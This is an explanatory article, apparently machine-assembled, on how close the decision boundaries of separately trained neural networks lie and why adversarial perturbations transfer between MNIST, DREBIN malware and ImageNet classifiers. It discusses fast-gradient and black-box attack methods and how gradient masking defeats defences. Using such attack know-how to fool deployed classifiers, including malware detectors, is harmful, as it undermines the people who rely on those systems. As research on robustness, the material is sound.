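# How close the decision boundaries of separately trained neural networks lie to one another

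## Decision boundaries, and distance measured along a direction

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which that label changes. Training starts with random values for the network's weights and adjusts them until the network labels most of the training examples correctly. Two networks trained separately on the same task therefore end with different weights and different boundaries, even if both label nearly every test image correctly. How much the boundaries differ matters to an attacker who can alter an input so that one network mislabels it and wants to know whether other networks will too. It also matters to anyone who runs several networks in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong, since this depends on their boundaries being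 different.

### Images as points, classifiers as regions

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel's brightness is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an image is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 axes. The distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. This is called the l2 norm of the difference. Turning one pixel from black to white moves an image by 1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 moves it by 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, so a faint change to every pixel can move an image farther than a large change to one. The longest possible move, from all black to all white, is 28.

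For each class i, the network computes a score f_i(x), and it predicts the class with the highest score. This divides the input space into one region per class, though a region may consist of several disconnected pieces. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x). Crossing this boundary changes the predicted class only where no third class scores higher than both. For inputs with 784 components, the equation generally defines a surface of 783 dimensions.

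For an input x and a direction d of length 1, the boundary distance of x along d is the smallest s > 0 for which x + s·d has a different predicted class from x. The margin m is the smallest boundary distance of x over all directions.

### Adversarial steps and transfer

Some directions reach the boundary much sooner than others, and finding one takes little computation. Training adjusts the weights, with the images fixed, to lower a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a poor score. One can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. These 784 rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest for very short steps.

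*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, mostly use a version that keeps the gradient's own proportions and fixes the l2 length of the step:

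x* = x + ε · ∇J(x, y) / ‖∇J(x, y)‖

Both are single steps along a straight line, and neither is designed to find the shortest distance to the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes this point about the sign method, which is designed for speed. The boundary is therefore near along an adversarial direction, but it may well be nearer along another.

Suppose the attacker computes such a step on one network, the source model, and tries the result on another, the target model. If the target also errs, the perturbation has transferred. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of perturbed images transferred between networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights, and even between networks trained on disjoint sets of images. To transfer, the step must be longer than both networks' boundary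 distances along that line. The absolute difference between those distances is the inter-boundary distance, which Tramèr and colleagues formalized. If it is small, a step that goes slightly past the source's boundary will usually cross the target's too.

### Rays, planes and small subspaces

Nobody compares the two surfaces whole, because they are too large to write down. Even for these tiny images, a grid with ten brightness levels per pixel has 10^784 points. Many networks have a simple structure, but it doesn't help much. Networks that use the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and every score is a linear function inside each one. The boundary of such a network is a patchwork of flat pieces, and listing them would mean going through the regions it crosses.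 Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that even counting the regions is #P-hard for a network with a single hidden layer, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless a widely believed conjecture fails. This is a worst-case result about counting, and a particular trained network could be easier, but it gives no reason to expect that listing two whole boundaries and comparing them would be practical.

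Tramèr and colleagues call evaluating the full boundary "usually intractable", so researchers examine only part of the input space. The smallest part they use is a ray, a half-line that starts at an input, and they measure one distance to the boundary along each ray. Tramèr and colleagues use rays in an adversarial direction, a random direction, and the legitimate direction, which points towards the nearest test example of another class.

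A plane through the input shows more than a single direction does, because colouring each point by predicted class reveals the shapes of the regions. As Paiton and colleagues point out, such a slice preserves the distances between its points, whereas the more familiar projection, which flattens the whole space onto a page, can put distant points on the same spot and distorts the distances between the rest. For piecewise-linear networks, a slice can be exact. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes every linear region and every piece of boundary on a slice without sampling, and is restricted to two dimensions to keep the problem tractable. On VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes.

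Subspaces of a few dozen dimensions lie between the plane and the full space. They can't be drawn and are too big to fill with a grid, so Paiton and colleagues measure along random directions inside them. Any cut shows only the part of the boundary that it meets, and the choice of cut can matter more than the choice of network. The flat example further down quantifies this.

### Finding the crossing

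A line search finds where the label changes along a ray by moving outwards in equal steps and stopping at the first step with a new label. Tramèr and colleagues use steps of 0.05. The result is accurate to within one step unless the ray enters another class's region and returns to the original class between two steps. In that case, the search misses the region and finds a later crossing, or none.

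Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, along a line on which an intruder's distance varies. Sampled points showed an unbroken stretch of "weak left", but the exact computation found a region of "strong left" inside it that the samples had missed. Their method follows the line and records each point where a unit in the network switches on or off. These points divide the line into pieces on which all scores are linear, so every tie between two scores can be found by solving a linear equation in one variable. Restricting the input to a line makes this computation practical, and it often ran in seconds on networks of more than 60,000 units. The method requires a piecewise-linear network and access to the weights.

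Binary search takes far fewer steps than a line search, but the crossing it finds is not necessarily the first. It starts with a near point that has the original label and a far point that does not, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends still meet that description. Ten halvings reduce an interval of length 10 to about 0.01, where a line search of the same precision could need a thousand steps. Suppose a ray leaves the original class at distance 1, re-enters it at 2 and leaves for good at 5, and the search runs from 0 to 8. The midpoint, 4, has the original label, so the search discards everything below 4 and closes in on 5, although the true boundary distance is 1. For this reason Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, take fixed steps until the label changes and only then halve the last interval. *Sign-OPT* (2019) also warns that binary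 search alone is good only within a small local region. The combined method can still miss regions narrower than one step, as a line search can, but it no longer skips over wide ones.

Binary search also needs a far point on the other side of the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes this explicit by starting from an input already there. A ray towards a correctly classified image of another class must cross a boundary, but a ray in an arbitrary direction may leave the valid pixel range, 0 to 1, before it reaches one. Tramèr and colleagues deal with this by drawing a random point from the input domain and keeping it only if the model assigns it a different class from x. This guarantees a crossing for that model but not for a second one measured along the same ray. Paiton and colleagues choose directions by combining the axes of their subspace with normally distributed weights, and report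 only the crossings within the pixel range. At least 40% of directions had such a crossing for an ordinarily trained network, and at least 60% for one trained to resist perturbations. An average boundary distance therefore includes only the rays with a recorded crossing, and those with the longest distances are the most likely to be missing.

### One flat boundary

How much further should the boundary be in a random direction than in the best one? Suppose the boundary is perfectly flat and lies at margin m from the input. Let w be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it (the boundary's unit normal). Moving a distance s along d brings the input closer by s times w·d, where w·d is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The crossing comes when s(w·d) = m, so the boundary distance is

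m / (w·d)

The distance to the decision boundary along w is m. For a two-class classifier with linear scores, the fast gradient step points exactly along w, so a single step follows the shortest path to the boundary.

The boundary is much farther away along a random direction. The squares of a unit vector's 784 components add up to 1, so each component of a random unit vector d has a root-mean-square size of 1/√784 = 1/28, and so does its component along w. With |w·d| at about 1/28, the boundary is about 28m away, or about 42m for the median direction among those that reach it. Half of all directions have a negative w·d, so they point away from the boundary and never reach it. With m = 1, a distance of 28 is already the full diagonal of the space of valid images, and most of the directions that do point toward the boundary would leave the valid pixel range before crossing it.

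Fawzi and colleagues avoid the misses by searching along each line in both directions. They also search subspaces of more than one dimension. In a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, the nearest point of a flat boundary is about √(n/k) margins away. For n = 784, that is about 20 margins in a random plane and 10 in a random eight-dimensional subspace. In a plane that contains w, the distance is exactly 1 margin. Two planes through the same image can therefore give distances to the same boundary that differ by a factor of about 20.

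### Two flat boundaries

Suppose a second model also has a flat boundary at margin m, and the two models' normals meet at an angle t. Along the first model's normal, the first boundary is at distance m and the second is at m/cos t, so the gap between them is m(1/cos t − 1). If the direction is instead chosen at random, the probability that the ray meets exactly one of the boundaries is t/180°, and the inter-boundary distance is undefined for such rays.

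| Cosine between the normals | Angle | Gap along the first normal | Random directions that meet only one boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.11m | 14% |
| 0.5 | 60° | m | 33% |
| 0.03 | 88° | 32m | 49% |

Cases like the last row occur in practice. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports average cosines between the input gradients of different networks, which correspond to the normals here. With a standard attack, the average was 0.185 among the models used to compute the perturbation and 0.024 between those models and the ones held back for testing. If the boundaries were flat and the margins equal, a cosine of 0.024 would mean a gap of about 41m.

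The two models' margins can also differ. If the second model's margin is m₂, the gap along the first normal becomes |m₂/cos t − m|, which can be zero even when the boundaries are steeply tilted relative to each other: at 60°, it is zero when m₂ is half of m. Two boundaries can therefore coincide on one ray and almost nowhere else. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports a related dependence on the margin. On the digits 8 and 9, models with better-aligned gradients also had more similar perturbations, but alignment was only a relative measure of transfer, because transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradients. For a given lead in score, a larger gradient means a smaller margin.

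Real boundaries are curved, so all of this helps in interpreting measurements but does not model trained networks. For a single boundary, the predictions are still surprisingly accurate. Fawzi and colleagues compared √(n/k) with distances measured on trained networks, in random subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured distances averaged 1.05 times the prediction for a small digit network, with a wide scatter (a standard deviation of 0.34), and 1.04 times for VGG-19, a large image network. For the digits, even the smallest of these subspaces had about eight dimensions. The distance to the boundary along a single random ray is much larger, and for that case their theorem covers only boundaries whose radius of curvature is at least about 3,900 margins.

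The local gradient is a poorer guide to the boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur traced the line from an image to its fast-gradient perturbation and found that it passed through many linear pieces of the network, more than a random line did. The gradients along the line differed from the one at the start by over 250% on average. This does not contradict Fawzi and colleagues, because a boundary can be nearly flat even when the scores on the way to it are not linear. But it means that the angle between two networks' gradients at an image may be a poor estimate of the angle between their boundaries further out, so the gap has to be measured at the boundaries themselves.

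## The 2017 measurement on handwritten digits and Android malware

Tramèr and colleagues describe their 2017 measurement as the first quantitative analysis of how similar different models' decision boundaries are. They concluded that the boundaries are close in "arbitrary" directions, adversarial or not. Their results support this well for adversarial directions, at least in the small models they tested, but the comparison they used for other directions is too easy to pass.

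### Three classifiers and two tasks

The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Logistic regression computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the input's components, so its boundaries consist of flat pieces. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. The network had four fully connected hidden layers of 300 ReLU units each and was trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. These models work very differently, so any agreement between their boundaries probably comes from the task rather than a shared design.

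Tramèr and colleagues used two datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a classifier has to sort into malware and harmless software. DREBIN describes each app with about 500,000 yes-or-no features. They kept 1,000 of these and used equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. Their models were more than 94% accurate on this reduced version of DREBIN.

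Switching one feature on or off moves an app by a distance of 1. The experimenters also allowed fractional values when measuring distances, because rounding every point to zeros and ones would have made the search along a line too coarse. The lines used to measure the DREBIN distances therefore pass through points that correspond to no possible app. The distances describe the classifiers' boundaries, but a malware author could not necessarily exploit them.

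### How the distances are defined

Each direction runs from the input x to a second point x′, scaled to length 1:

d = (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

As before, x′ in the legitimate direction is the nearest test example of another class, and x′ in the random direction is a uniformly drawn point that the source model classifies differently from x. In the adversarial direction, x′ is a perturbed copy of x meant to fool the source model. For the logistic regression and the network, a single step of the fast gradient method with an l2 length of 5 produces this copy. The support vector machine needs a different attack, which Tramèr and colleagues took from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016).

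If MIN-DIST_d(f, x) stands for the boundary distance of x along d for a model f, the inter-boundary distance between the source f₁ and the target f₂ is:

INTER-DIST_d(f₁, f₂, x) = |MIN-DIST_d(f₁, x) − MIN-DIST_d(f₂, x)|

Both models are tested along the same line. In the adversarial and random cases, only the source model determines that line, so swapping source and target changes the line and can change the gap. The legitimate direction depends only on the data, so swapping the models makes no difference in that case.

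The line search moves in steps of 0.05 and rounds both distances up, so the error in a single gap stays below 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues average the results over the whole test set. They pair each source model with targets of all three kinds, including its own. A pair of logistic regressions is not very informative, because logistic regression has essentially one best solution for a given training set, while two networks can reach quite different solutions.

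They also repeated the measurements with an attack of size 80 in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares.

### The distances they found

The boundary was nearest in adversarial directions, farther in legitimate ones and farthest in random ones. This fits the earlier observation that random noise rarely causes a misclassification.

On both datasets and with both norms, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the source model's boundary for most pairs of models and most directions. Most of the values appear only in bar charts, but the text gives approximate distances for logistic regression on MNIST. In the legitimate direction, its boundary was about 4 from the input, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

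The exact figures are for two networks trained on MNIST. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the input image, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries averaged 0.32, about a fifth of that distance. A change of 1.64 spread evenly over the image would alter each pixel's brightness by 0.06, and a change of 0.32 would alter it by 0.01.

The exception was the support vector machine as source, with much larger gaps along its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues think this is likely due to its "one-vs-rest" design, which poses a different optimization problem for the attack. Ten separate classifiers each learn to tell one digit from the other nine, and the model picks the digit with the highest score. If the attack on an image of a 3 simply moves in the direction that lowers the score for 3 fastest, another digit might overtake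 3 sooner in a different direction, and there is less reason to expect the attack to lead straight to another model's boundary. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

The exception also shows that the gap depends on how the direction is chosen as well as on the two models, so it can't be read as a general distance between their boundaries. The logistic regression and the support vector machine have the same two boundaries whichever is the source, yet the gap is much larger when the direction is computed on the support vector machine. Perturbations transfer readily in the other order. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the samples computed on a logistic regression.

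### Why overshooting leads to transfer

If the source's boundary is at a distance of 1.5 from an image and the target's is at 1.9 along the same line, the gap is 0.4. A step of 1.7 fools only the source, while a step of 2.0 crosses both boundaries. If the target's boundary is at 1.1 instead, the gap is still 0.4, but any step that reaches the source's boundary has already crossed the target's. So a step that exceeds the distance to the source's boundary by more than the gap always crosses both boundaries, and a shorter step sometimes does too.

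For the two networks, the averages of 1.64 and 0.32 add up to 1.96. The attack had a norm of 5, about two and a half times as much. Tramèr and colleagues infer that adversarial perturbations transfer because they go far enough past the source's boundary to cross the target's as well.

A norm of 5 is large, since a step of about 4 toward a real example of another digit takes an average image across the logistic regression's boundary. The actual steps were probably somewhat shorter, because the perturbed images are clipped to the valid pixel range and MNIST images have many black pixels that can't get darker. If clipping removed half of the squared length, a step of 5 would shrink to about 3.5, which is still well above 1.96.

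The gap can vary widely between images even when its mean is 0.32. It would have that mean if 19 images out of 20 had a gap of 0.07 and the twentieth had a gap of 5. If the source's boundary were 1.64 away for all of them and the target's boundary lay beyond it, a step of 5 would transfer for the nineteen and fail for the twentieth. The means do limit how often this can happen. If the step needed to cross both boundaries averages at most 1.96, no more than 1.96/5 = 39% of images can need a step of 5 or longer, so a step of 5 must cross both boundaries for at least 61%. Both models may still not be wrong where the step ends, since the line may have re-entered the original class by then.

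Actual transfer was more frequent. In a separate experiment with two fully connected digit networks, Tramèr and colleagues found that 95% of fast gradient steps transferred, counting only images that both networks had labelled correctly and steps that had fooled the source network. They also tried a method that searches only the region around the image where the source network is exactly linear. They note that it may find smaller perturbations than the fast gradient method, but only 17% of these transferred. We would expect this difference if overshooting matters, but the two methods also choose different directions, so step length may not fully explain it.

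The fast gradient method's transfer rate was only 68% between two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and are more commonly used for images. The paper gives no boundary distances for these networks, so it is unclear whether their boundaries were farther apart or the steps overshot by less.

*FlyHack* (2026) offers a more recent comparison of step lengths, covering 50 networks modelled on the wiring of the fly's visual system and six convolutional networks. When the perturbations were scaled to each source separately, they transferred between the fly networks at a rate of 0.15 and between convolutional networks of the same size at 0.29. With one fixed bound for all sources, the rates were 0.61 and 0.50. The overshoot argument predicts this increase if the individually scaled steps were mostly the shorter ones. But each convolutional rate is based on only 24 outcomes,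 and the study presents the rates as merely descriptive.

### When the target is adversarially trained

Researchers knew by 2017 that perturbations could transfer even to networks with explicit defences, such as adversarial training. A defence might stop direct attacks by moving the boundary away from the data, which should also make attacks from other models harder. Or it might leave the boundary roughly where it was and spoil the gradient that the attacker relies on, which is known as gradient masking. An attacker could then compute the direction of the perturbation on an undefended network and still find the boundary nearby.

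Tramèr and colleagues favour gradient masking. To see how far adversarial training displaces the boundary, they repeated the measurement with an undefended network as source and an adversarially trained one as target. The gap increased in all three directions. In the adversarial direction, it roughly doubled:

| Target network | Mean gap | Source's distance plus gap | Possible range of the target's mean distance | Images for which a step of 5 must cross both boundaries |
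|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.32 | 1.96 | 1.32 to 1.96 | at least 61% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.63 | 2.27 | 1.01 to 2.27 | at least 55% |

The last two columns are calculated from the means. The sum for the defended target, 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, is still less than half of the attack's norm.

This is good evidence that the defended network's boundary had not moved far along the source's adversarial direction. The target's mean distance can have been at most 2.27, or 38% more than the source's. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show that the boundary moved outwards. The comparison also doesn't measure the distance in the defended network's own worst direction. Gradient masking means that the boundary is still close there, and measuring that distance would require an attack that does not depend on the damaged gradient.

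The result also shouldn't be extended to adversarial training in general. Tramèr and colleagues point to follow-up work on an improved procedure that makes networks more robust to transferred perturbations. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how that procedure affects the boundary. The paper measures boundary distances on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, along directions computed on the network Inception-v3. Distance here is the largest change to any single pixel (L∞), apparently on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. With the simplest attack, the boundary was 40.2 away on average for an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and 54.7 away for a version trained with the improved procedure, which adds perturbed images from other models. With the paper's own attack, the distances were 19.2 and 41.6.

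Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary, which they measured along each network's own adversarial directions. How much protection this gives is less clear. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) measured distances on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a network trained to withstand pixel changes up to a fixed limit, the mean distance to the boundary was smaller than that limit.

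### Are the boundaries close in arbitrary directions?

The claim that the gap is small in every direction is based on the gap being smaller than the distance to the source's boundary. This is a weak requirement. If the source's boundary is at distance 10, a gap below 10 means only that the target's boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 20. If it lies at 19, a step would have to be almost twice as long to cross it as to cross the source's boundary, and it would be odd to call the two boundaries close.

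Two models with unrelated distances could pass the same test. Suppose that each model's distances are normally distributed across images, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the two models' distances are independent. The mean gap would then be 1.13 × 3 = 3.4, about a third of the mean distance. The gap will be smaller than the distance as long as the models have similar typical distances that do not vary too much.

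In the adversarial direction, unrelated distances around 1.64 would also produce a mean gap of 0.32 if their standard deviation were 0.28. The paper does not report the spread, so agreement image by image remains unproven. The typical distance is still informative, because the direction was computed on the source network alone. If the target's boundary had no relation to that direction, one would expect it to be about as far away as in a random direction. Instead, its mean distance was at most 1.96, so the two networks' boundaries are clearly related in this direction.

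Some agreement is unavoidable in the legitimate direction, which runs from one test image to another with a different label. If both models classify both images correctly, both boundaries must cross the line between the images. If each crossing fell at an independent random point on that line, the mean distance would be half the line's length and the mean gap a third of it. The gap would then be two thirds of the distance, which would still pass the test. The logistic regression's gap was smaller relative to the distance, at less than 1 for a distance of about 4. This is evidence of real agreement, but it would be stronger if we knew that the crossings do not simply bunch near the middle of the line for every model.

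The random direction is also flawed, because it is not very random. It runs from the original image to an image of uniform noise, so it always has a large component towards mid-grey. Suppose the original has 784 pixels, each either 0 or 1, which is roughly true of an MNIST digit. The noise minus the image then averages +½ at a black pixel and −½ at a white one. For two independently drawn noise images, the expected product of these differences is ¼ per pixel, or 196 in total, while the squared length of each difference averages ⅓ per pixel, or about 261. The cosine between two of these "random" directions is therefore about 196/261 = 0.75. For directions with no preferred orientation (isotropic ones), it would typically be within a few hundredths of zero.

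All of these directions make an angle of about 30° with the line from the digit to a uniformly grey image, so moving along any of them fades the digit while adding noise. Halfway along, the average difference in brightness between ink and background has dropped by half. Two models could change their labels at similar points because both need a certain amount of contrast, and this would be weak evidence about directions that don't change the contrast.

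The condition on the endpoint narrows the choice further. Suppose, for example, that the source model labels most noise images as 8. Random directions from the other digits then mostly test the boundary with the 8s, and valid endpoints for the 8s themselves are hard to find. On DREBIN, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.75 if the random points have fractional features, and 0.5 if every feature is 0 or 1.

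A stricter test would start with directions chosen without using either model. The flat-boundary estimate implies that most isotropic lines leave the valid pixel range without meeting a boundary, so the test would have to report how many lines cross both boundaries, only one, or neither within that range. Leaving out lines that miss either boundary would make the models look more alike than they are. For lines that cross both, the gap between the two distances should be compared with the gap after shuffling, which pairs each source distance with the target's distance for a different image. If shuffling makes no difference, the models share only a typical distance. For adversarial directions, it would be useful to compare the distances to the target's boundary along the source's direction, the target's own direction, and an isotropic one. The closer the first distance is to the second, the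 more of the attack transfers. Finally, the test could report the share of images for which a step of a given length crosses both boundaries. The overshoot argument depends on this share, which the mean distances only bound.

### Later networks

No one seems to have repeated the INTER-DIST measurement on newer networks, including those of 2025 and 2026, although a limited search could have missed a repeat. Later papers still assume its conclusion. Zeng and colleagues start from the premise that the boundaries of different models are close, citing the 2017 result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats it as an observed fact that, for many architectures and tasks, training from different starting weights leads to very similar boundaries.

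Some recent studies do related work but do not repeat the 2017 measurement. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) draws the regions in which several models still recognise a photograph of a cat, in a wide view and in a close view around the image, so readers can compare the regions by eye for that one image. Paiton and colleagues compare the distributions of boundary distances for two architectures, but two networks can have the same distribution while their boundaries lie in different places along any given line. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks to obtain an upper limit on the distance from a point to a network's own boundary. It also reports that in networks trained far beyond the point of lowest test loss, points away from the boundary often had gradients so small that the computer recorded them as zero. This would be a problem for a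 repeat of the 2017 measurement, because the fast gradient method has no direction to follow from such a point.

The nearest thing to a repeat is in Zeng and colleagues, who tested 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They report the mean distance to several networks' boundaries along the gradient signs of Inception-v3 and, in another table, Inception-v3's own mean distance along its adversarial direction, which was 26.3. They do not subtract one from the other, but if both tables use the same directions and images, the difference between two means is a lower limit on the mean gap:

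| Target network | Mean distance along Inception-v3's direction | Mean gap, at least | Gap as a share of Inception-v3's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 35.7 | 9.5 | 36% |
| Inception-v4 | 39.6 | 13.4 | 51% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 40.2 | 13.9 | 53% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 54.7 | 28.5 | 108% |

For the two digit networks of 2017, the corresponding share was 20%, and that was for the full mean gap. The ImageNet networks therefore seem relatively farther apart. For the adversarially trained one, the gap is at least as large as the source's distance. The comparison is rough because the norms differ and the ImageNet networks have different architectures, whereas the 0.32 came from two networks of the same kind.

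Zeng and colleagues also compared the gradients of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, first at the original image and then near the boundaries. The cosine rose from 0.016 to 0.018, and to 0.023 when they averaged Inception-v3's gradient over twenty boundary points. They take this increase as support for their attack, which uses such averaged gradients and does outperform competing attacks. But at a cosine of 0.023, the gradients are still almost at right angles. If the two boundaries were nearly parallel, the cosine would probably be much closer to 1. The method may account for part of the difference. It finds boundary points by shrinking a random step by 40% at a time until the original label returns, so it stops somewhat short of the boundary.

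These distances also do not directly predict transfer rates. The attacks in the study could change each pixel by at most 16, about 40% of the mean distance of 39.6 to Inception-v4's boundary. But a standard attack computed on Inception-v3 still fooled Inception-v4 on 50.6% of the images. This attack takes ten short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can turn towards a nearer part of the boundary than the one in its initial direction.

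## Five ImageNet networks compared on the same planes

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the boundaries of five pretrained networks that classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These networks are much larger than those in the measurement on digits and malware, which came a year later. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. The 100 test images were drawn at random from the validation images that all five networks classify correctly. The networks classify only 68% to 75% of the whole validation set correctly, so these images are easier than average, and the boundaries around harder ones might look different.

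Liu and colleagues give the size of a change as its root mean square deviation (RMSD), with brightness running from 0 to 255:

RMSD = √(Σ (x*_i − x_i)² / N)

Here N is the number of components of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for such networks, has 150,528 components, so the RMSD is the l2 distance divided by about 388. This division makes distances comparable across images of different sizes. For the digit networks of 2017, the boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, an RMSD of about 15.

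### Maps of one photograph

Liu and colleagues compared the networks' boundaries on a plane through a single photograph of an anemone fish. The plane's two perpendicular axes are VGG-16's gradient at the photograph and a random direction. For each of the five networks, they coloured every point of the plane by the label the network gives it.

Near the photograph, the correct label fills a central area in all five maps, and the outlines of these areas nearly coincide. Each area is narrower along the gradient than along the random axis, although the gradient comes from only one of the five networks. The areas are also narrow in the backward direction, where the score for the correct class should rise. Moving backward would never cross a flat boundary, so the gradient at the photograph is a reliable guide only for short steps.

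Farther out, the maps differ, even among the three ResNets. Each network assigns between 9 and 21 labels across the whole plane, at most about 2% of those available.

VGG-16's map also has a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct area. The other four maps have no such hole, so a perturbation that ends there fools only VGG-16. The five boundaries therefore align only in their outer outlines. Along a ray through the hole, VGG-16's boundary distance is short because the label changes at the hole's edge, while the other networks keep the correct label until much farther out.

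Liu and colleagues judged the alignment by eye, on one plane through one image, and other images would probably differ. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, took 1,000 digit images and computed 100 perturbations of each that ended very close to one network's boundary. They tried them on 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their starting weights, and recorded the share of networks that each perturbation fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all perturbations, but only 0.02 on average among perturbations of the same image. Whether other networks' boundaries are close by therefore depends mainly on the image, and the anemone fish image may show closer alignment than is typical.

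### Gradients almost at right angles

Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients at all 100 images. The average cosine was 0.03 or 0.04 between two ResNets and 0.01 or 0.02 for every other pair, which corresponds to angles of about 88 to 89 degrees. If two networks' boundaries were flat and lay at the same distance m from an image, a cosine of 0.04 would put them 24m apart along the first network's gradient, and a cosine of 0.01 would put them 99m apart. Under these assumptions, it seems impossible for the outlines to nearly coincide.

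Even a small cosine can matter in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where two unrelated random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/388 = 0.0026, positive or negative. Over 100 images, these would nearly average out. A mean of 0.02 is about eight times this typical size, so if the boundaries were flat, moving along VGG-16's gradient would reach another network's boundary about eight times sooner than moving in a typical random direction. This fits the narrower areas on the map, but it does not explain why VGG-16's own outline lies in the same place as the others, since a flat boundary would put it about 50 times closer than the other networks' outlines.

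Curvature can explain the rest. Suppose that along some line, a network's lead for the correct class over the best wrong class is

L(s) = 10 − s/2 + sin(2πs + φ)

The lead L falls steadily from 10 and would reach zero at s = 20, except that a small ripple is added to it. Suppose that two networks have the same steady decline and differ only in φ, which shifts the ripple. At s = 0 the slope of L can be anything from −6.8 to 5.8, depending on φ, so the two networks' slopes there may even have opposite signs, and one can infer almost nothing about the decline from them. Yet both networks' labels must change somewhere between s = 18 and s = 22, because the ripple never changes the lead by more than 1. In many dimensions, ripples that run in different directions in different networks would similarly make the networks' gradients nearly perpendicular. A ripple deep enough to reduce the lead to zero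 close to the image would produce a hole.

This is a toy model, but it accounts for some observations that are otherwise hard to explain. Liu and colleagues plotted the networks' scores along their gradients and found that the curves were far from straight. Zeng and colleagues found that the cosine between the gradients of two Inception networks stays near 0.02 even close to the boundary. Such a low cosine is what one would expect if the boundaries are wrinkled surfaces that follow the same broad course, but it would make no sense if they were smooth and coincided.

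### Small and large perturbations

If the networks' boundaries align only in overall shape, small perturbations should rarely transfer between networks, while large ones should transfer often. Liu and colleagues tested both sizes. The "optimized" perturbations in the table come from an attack that takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

| Perturbation | RMSD | Accuracy of networks not used to compute it |
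|---|---|---|
| Optimized on one network, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84–100% |
| Optimized on one network, large | 22.5 to 23.8 | 5–39% |
| One fast gradient step | about 23.5 | 7–25% |
| Optimized on four networks together | 17 to 18 | 0–6% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |

The small perturbations fooled their own source network on every image, so the networks' mean margins can be at most 1.2 to 1.6. They rarely fooled the other networks. Most perturbations of size about 23 did transfer. Noise of the same size caused far fewer errors, though GoogLeNet still mislabelled a third of the noisy images. Some of the transfer at this size is probably due to general damage to the image, but most of it depends on the perturbation's direction. Perturbations computed on four networks together were smaller yet transferred almost every time, which also suggests that direction matters.

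The ResNets' gradients are slightly more similar to one another than to those of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. This similarity seems to help perturbations transfer between ResNets close to the image, but not farther out. On average across the published percentages, small perturbations computed on a ResNet fooled another ResNet in 11.5% of cases and VGG-16 or GoogLeNet in 4.7%. With large optimized perturbations, the rates were 81% and 83%. However, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are also more sensitive to noise, which may have hidden a remaining advantage between ResNets at the larger size.

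The cosine between two networks' gradients also cannot explain why perturbed images transfer better in one direction than the other, because it is the same in both directions. ResNet-152 correctly labelled 39% of the images perturbed on GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet correctly labelled 11% of those perturbed on ResNet-152.

### The first point that fools both networks

Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest step along one network's gradient that makes both that network and a second one err. They call the step's size the minimal transferable RMSD. When they computed perturbations on VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-152, this value was below 81 for all 100 images with the fast gradient method and below 87 with the sign version. An RMSD of 81 is almost a third of the full brightness range, so some images must change drastically before both networks err.

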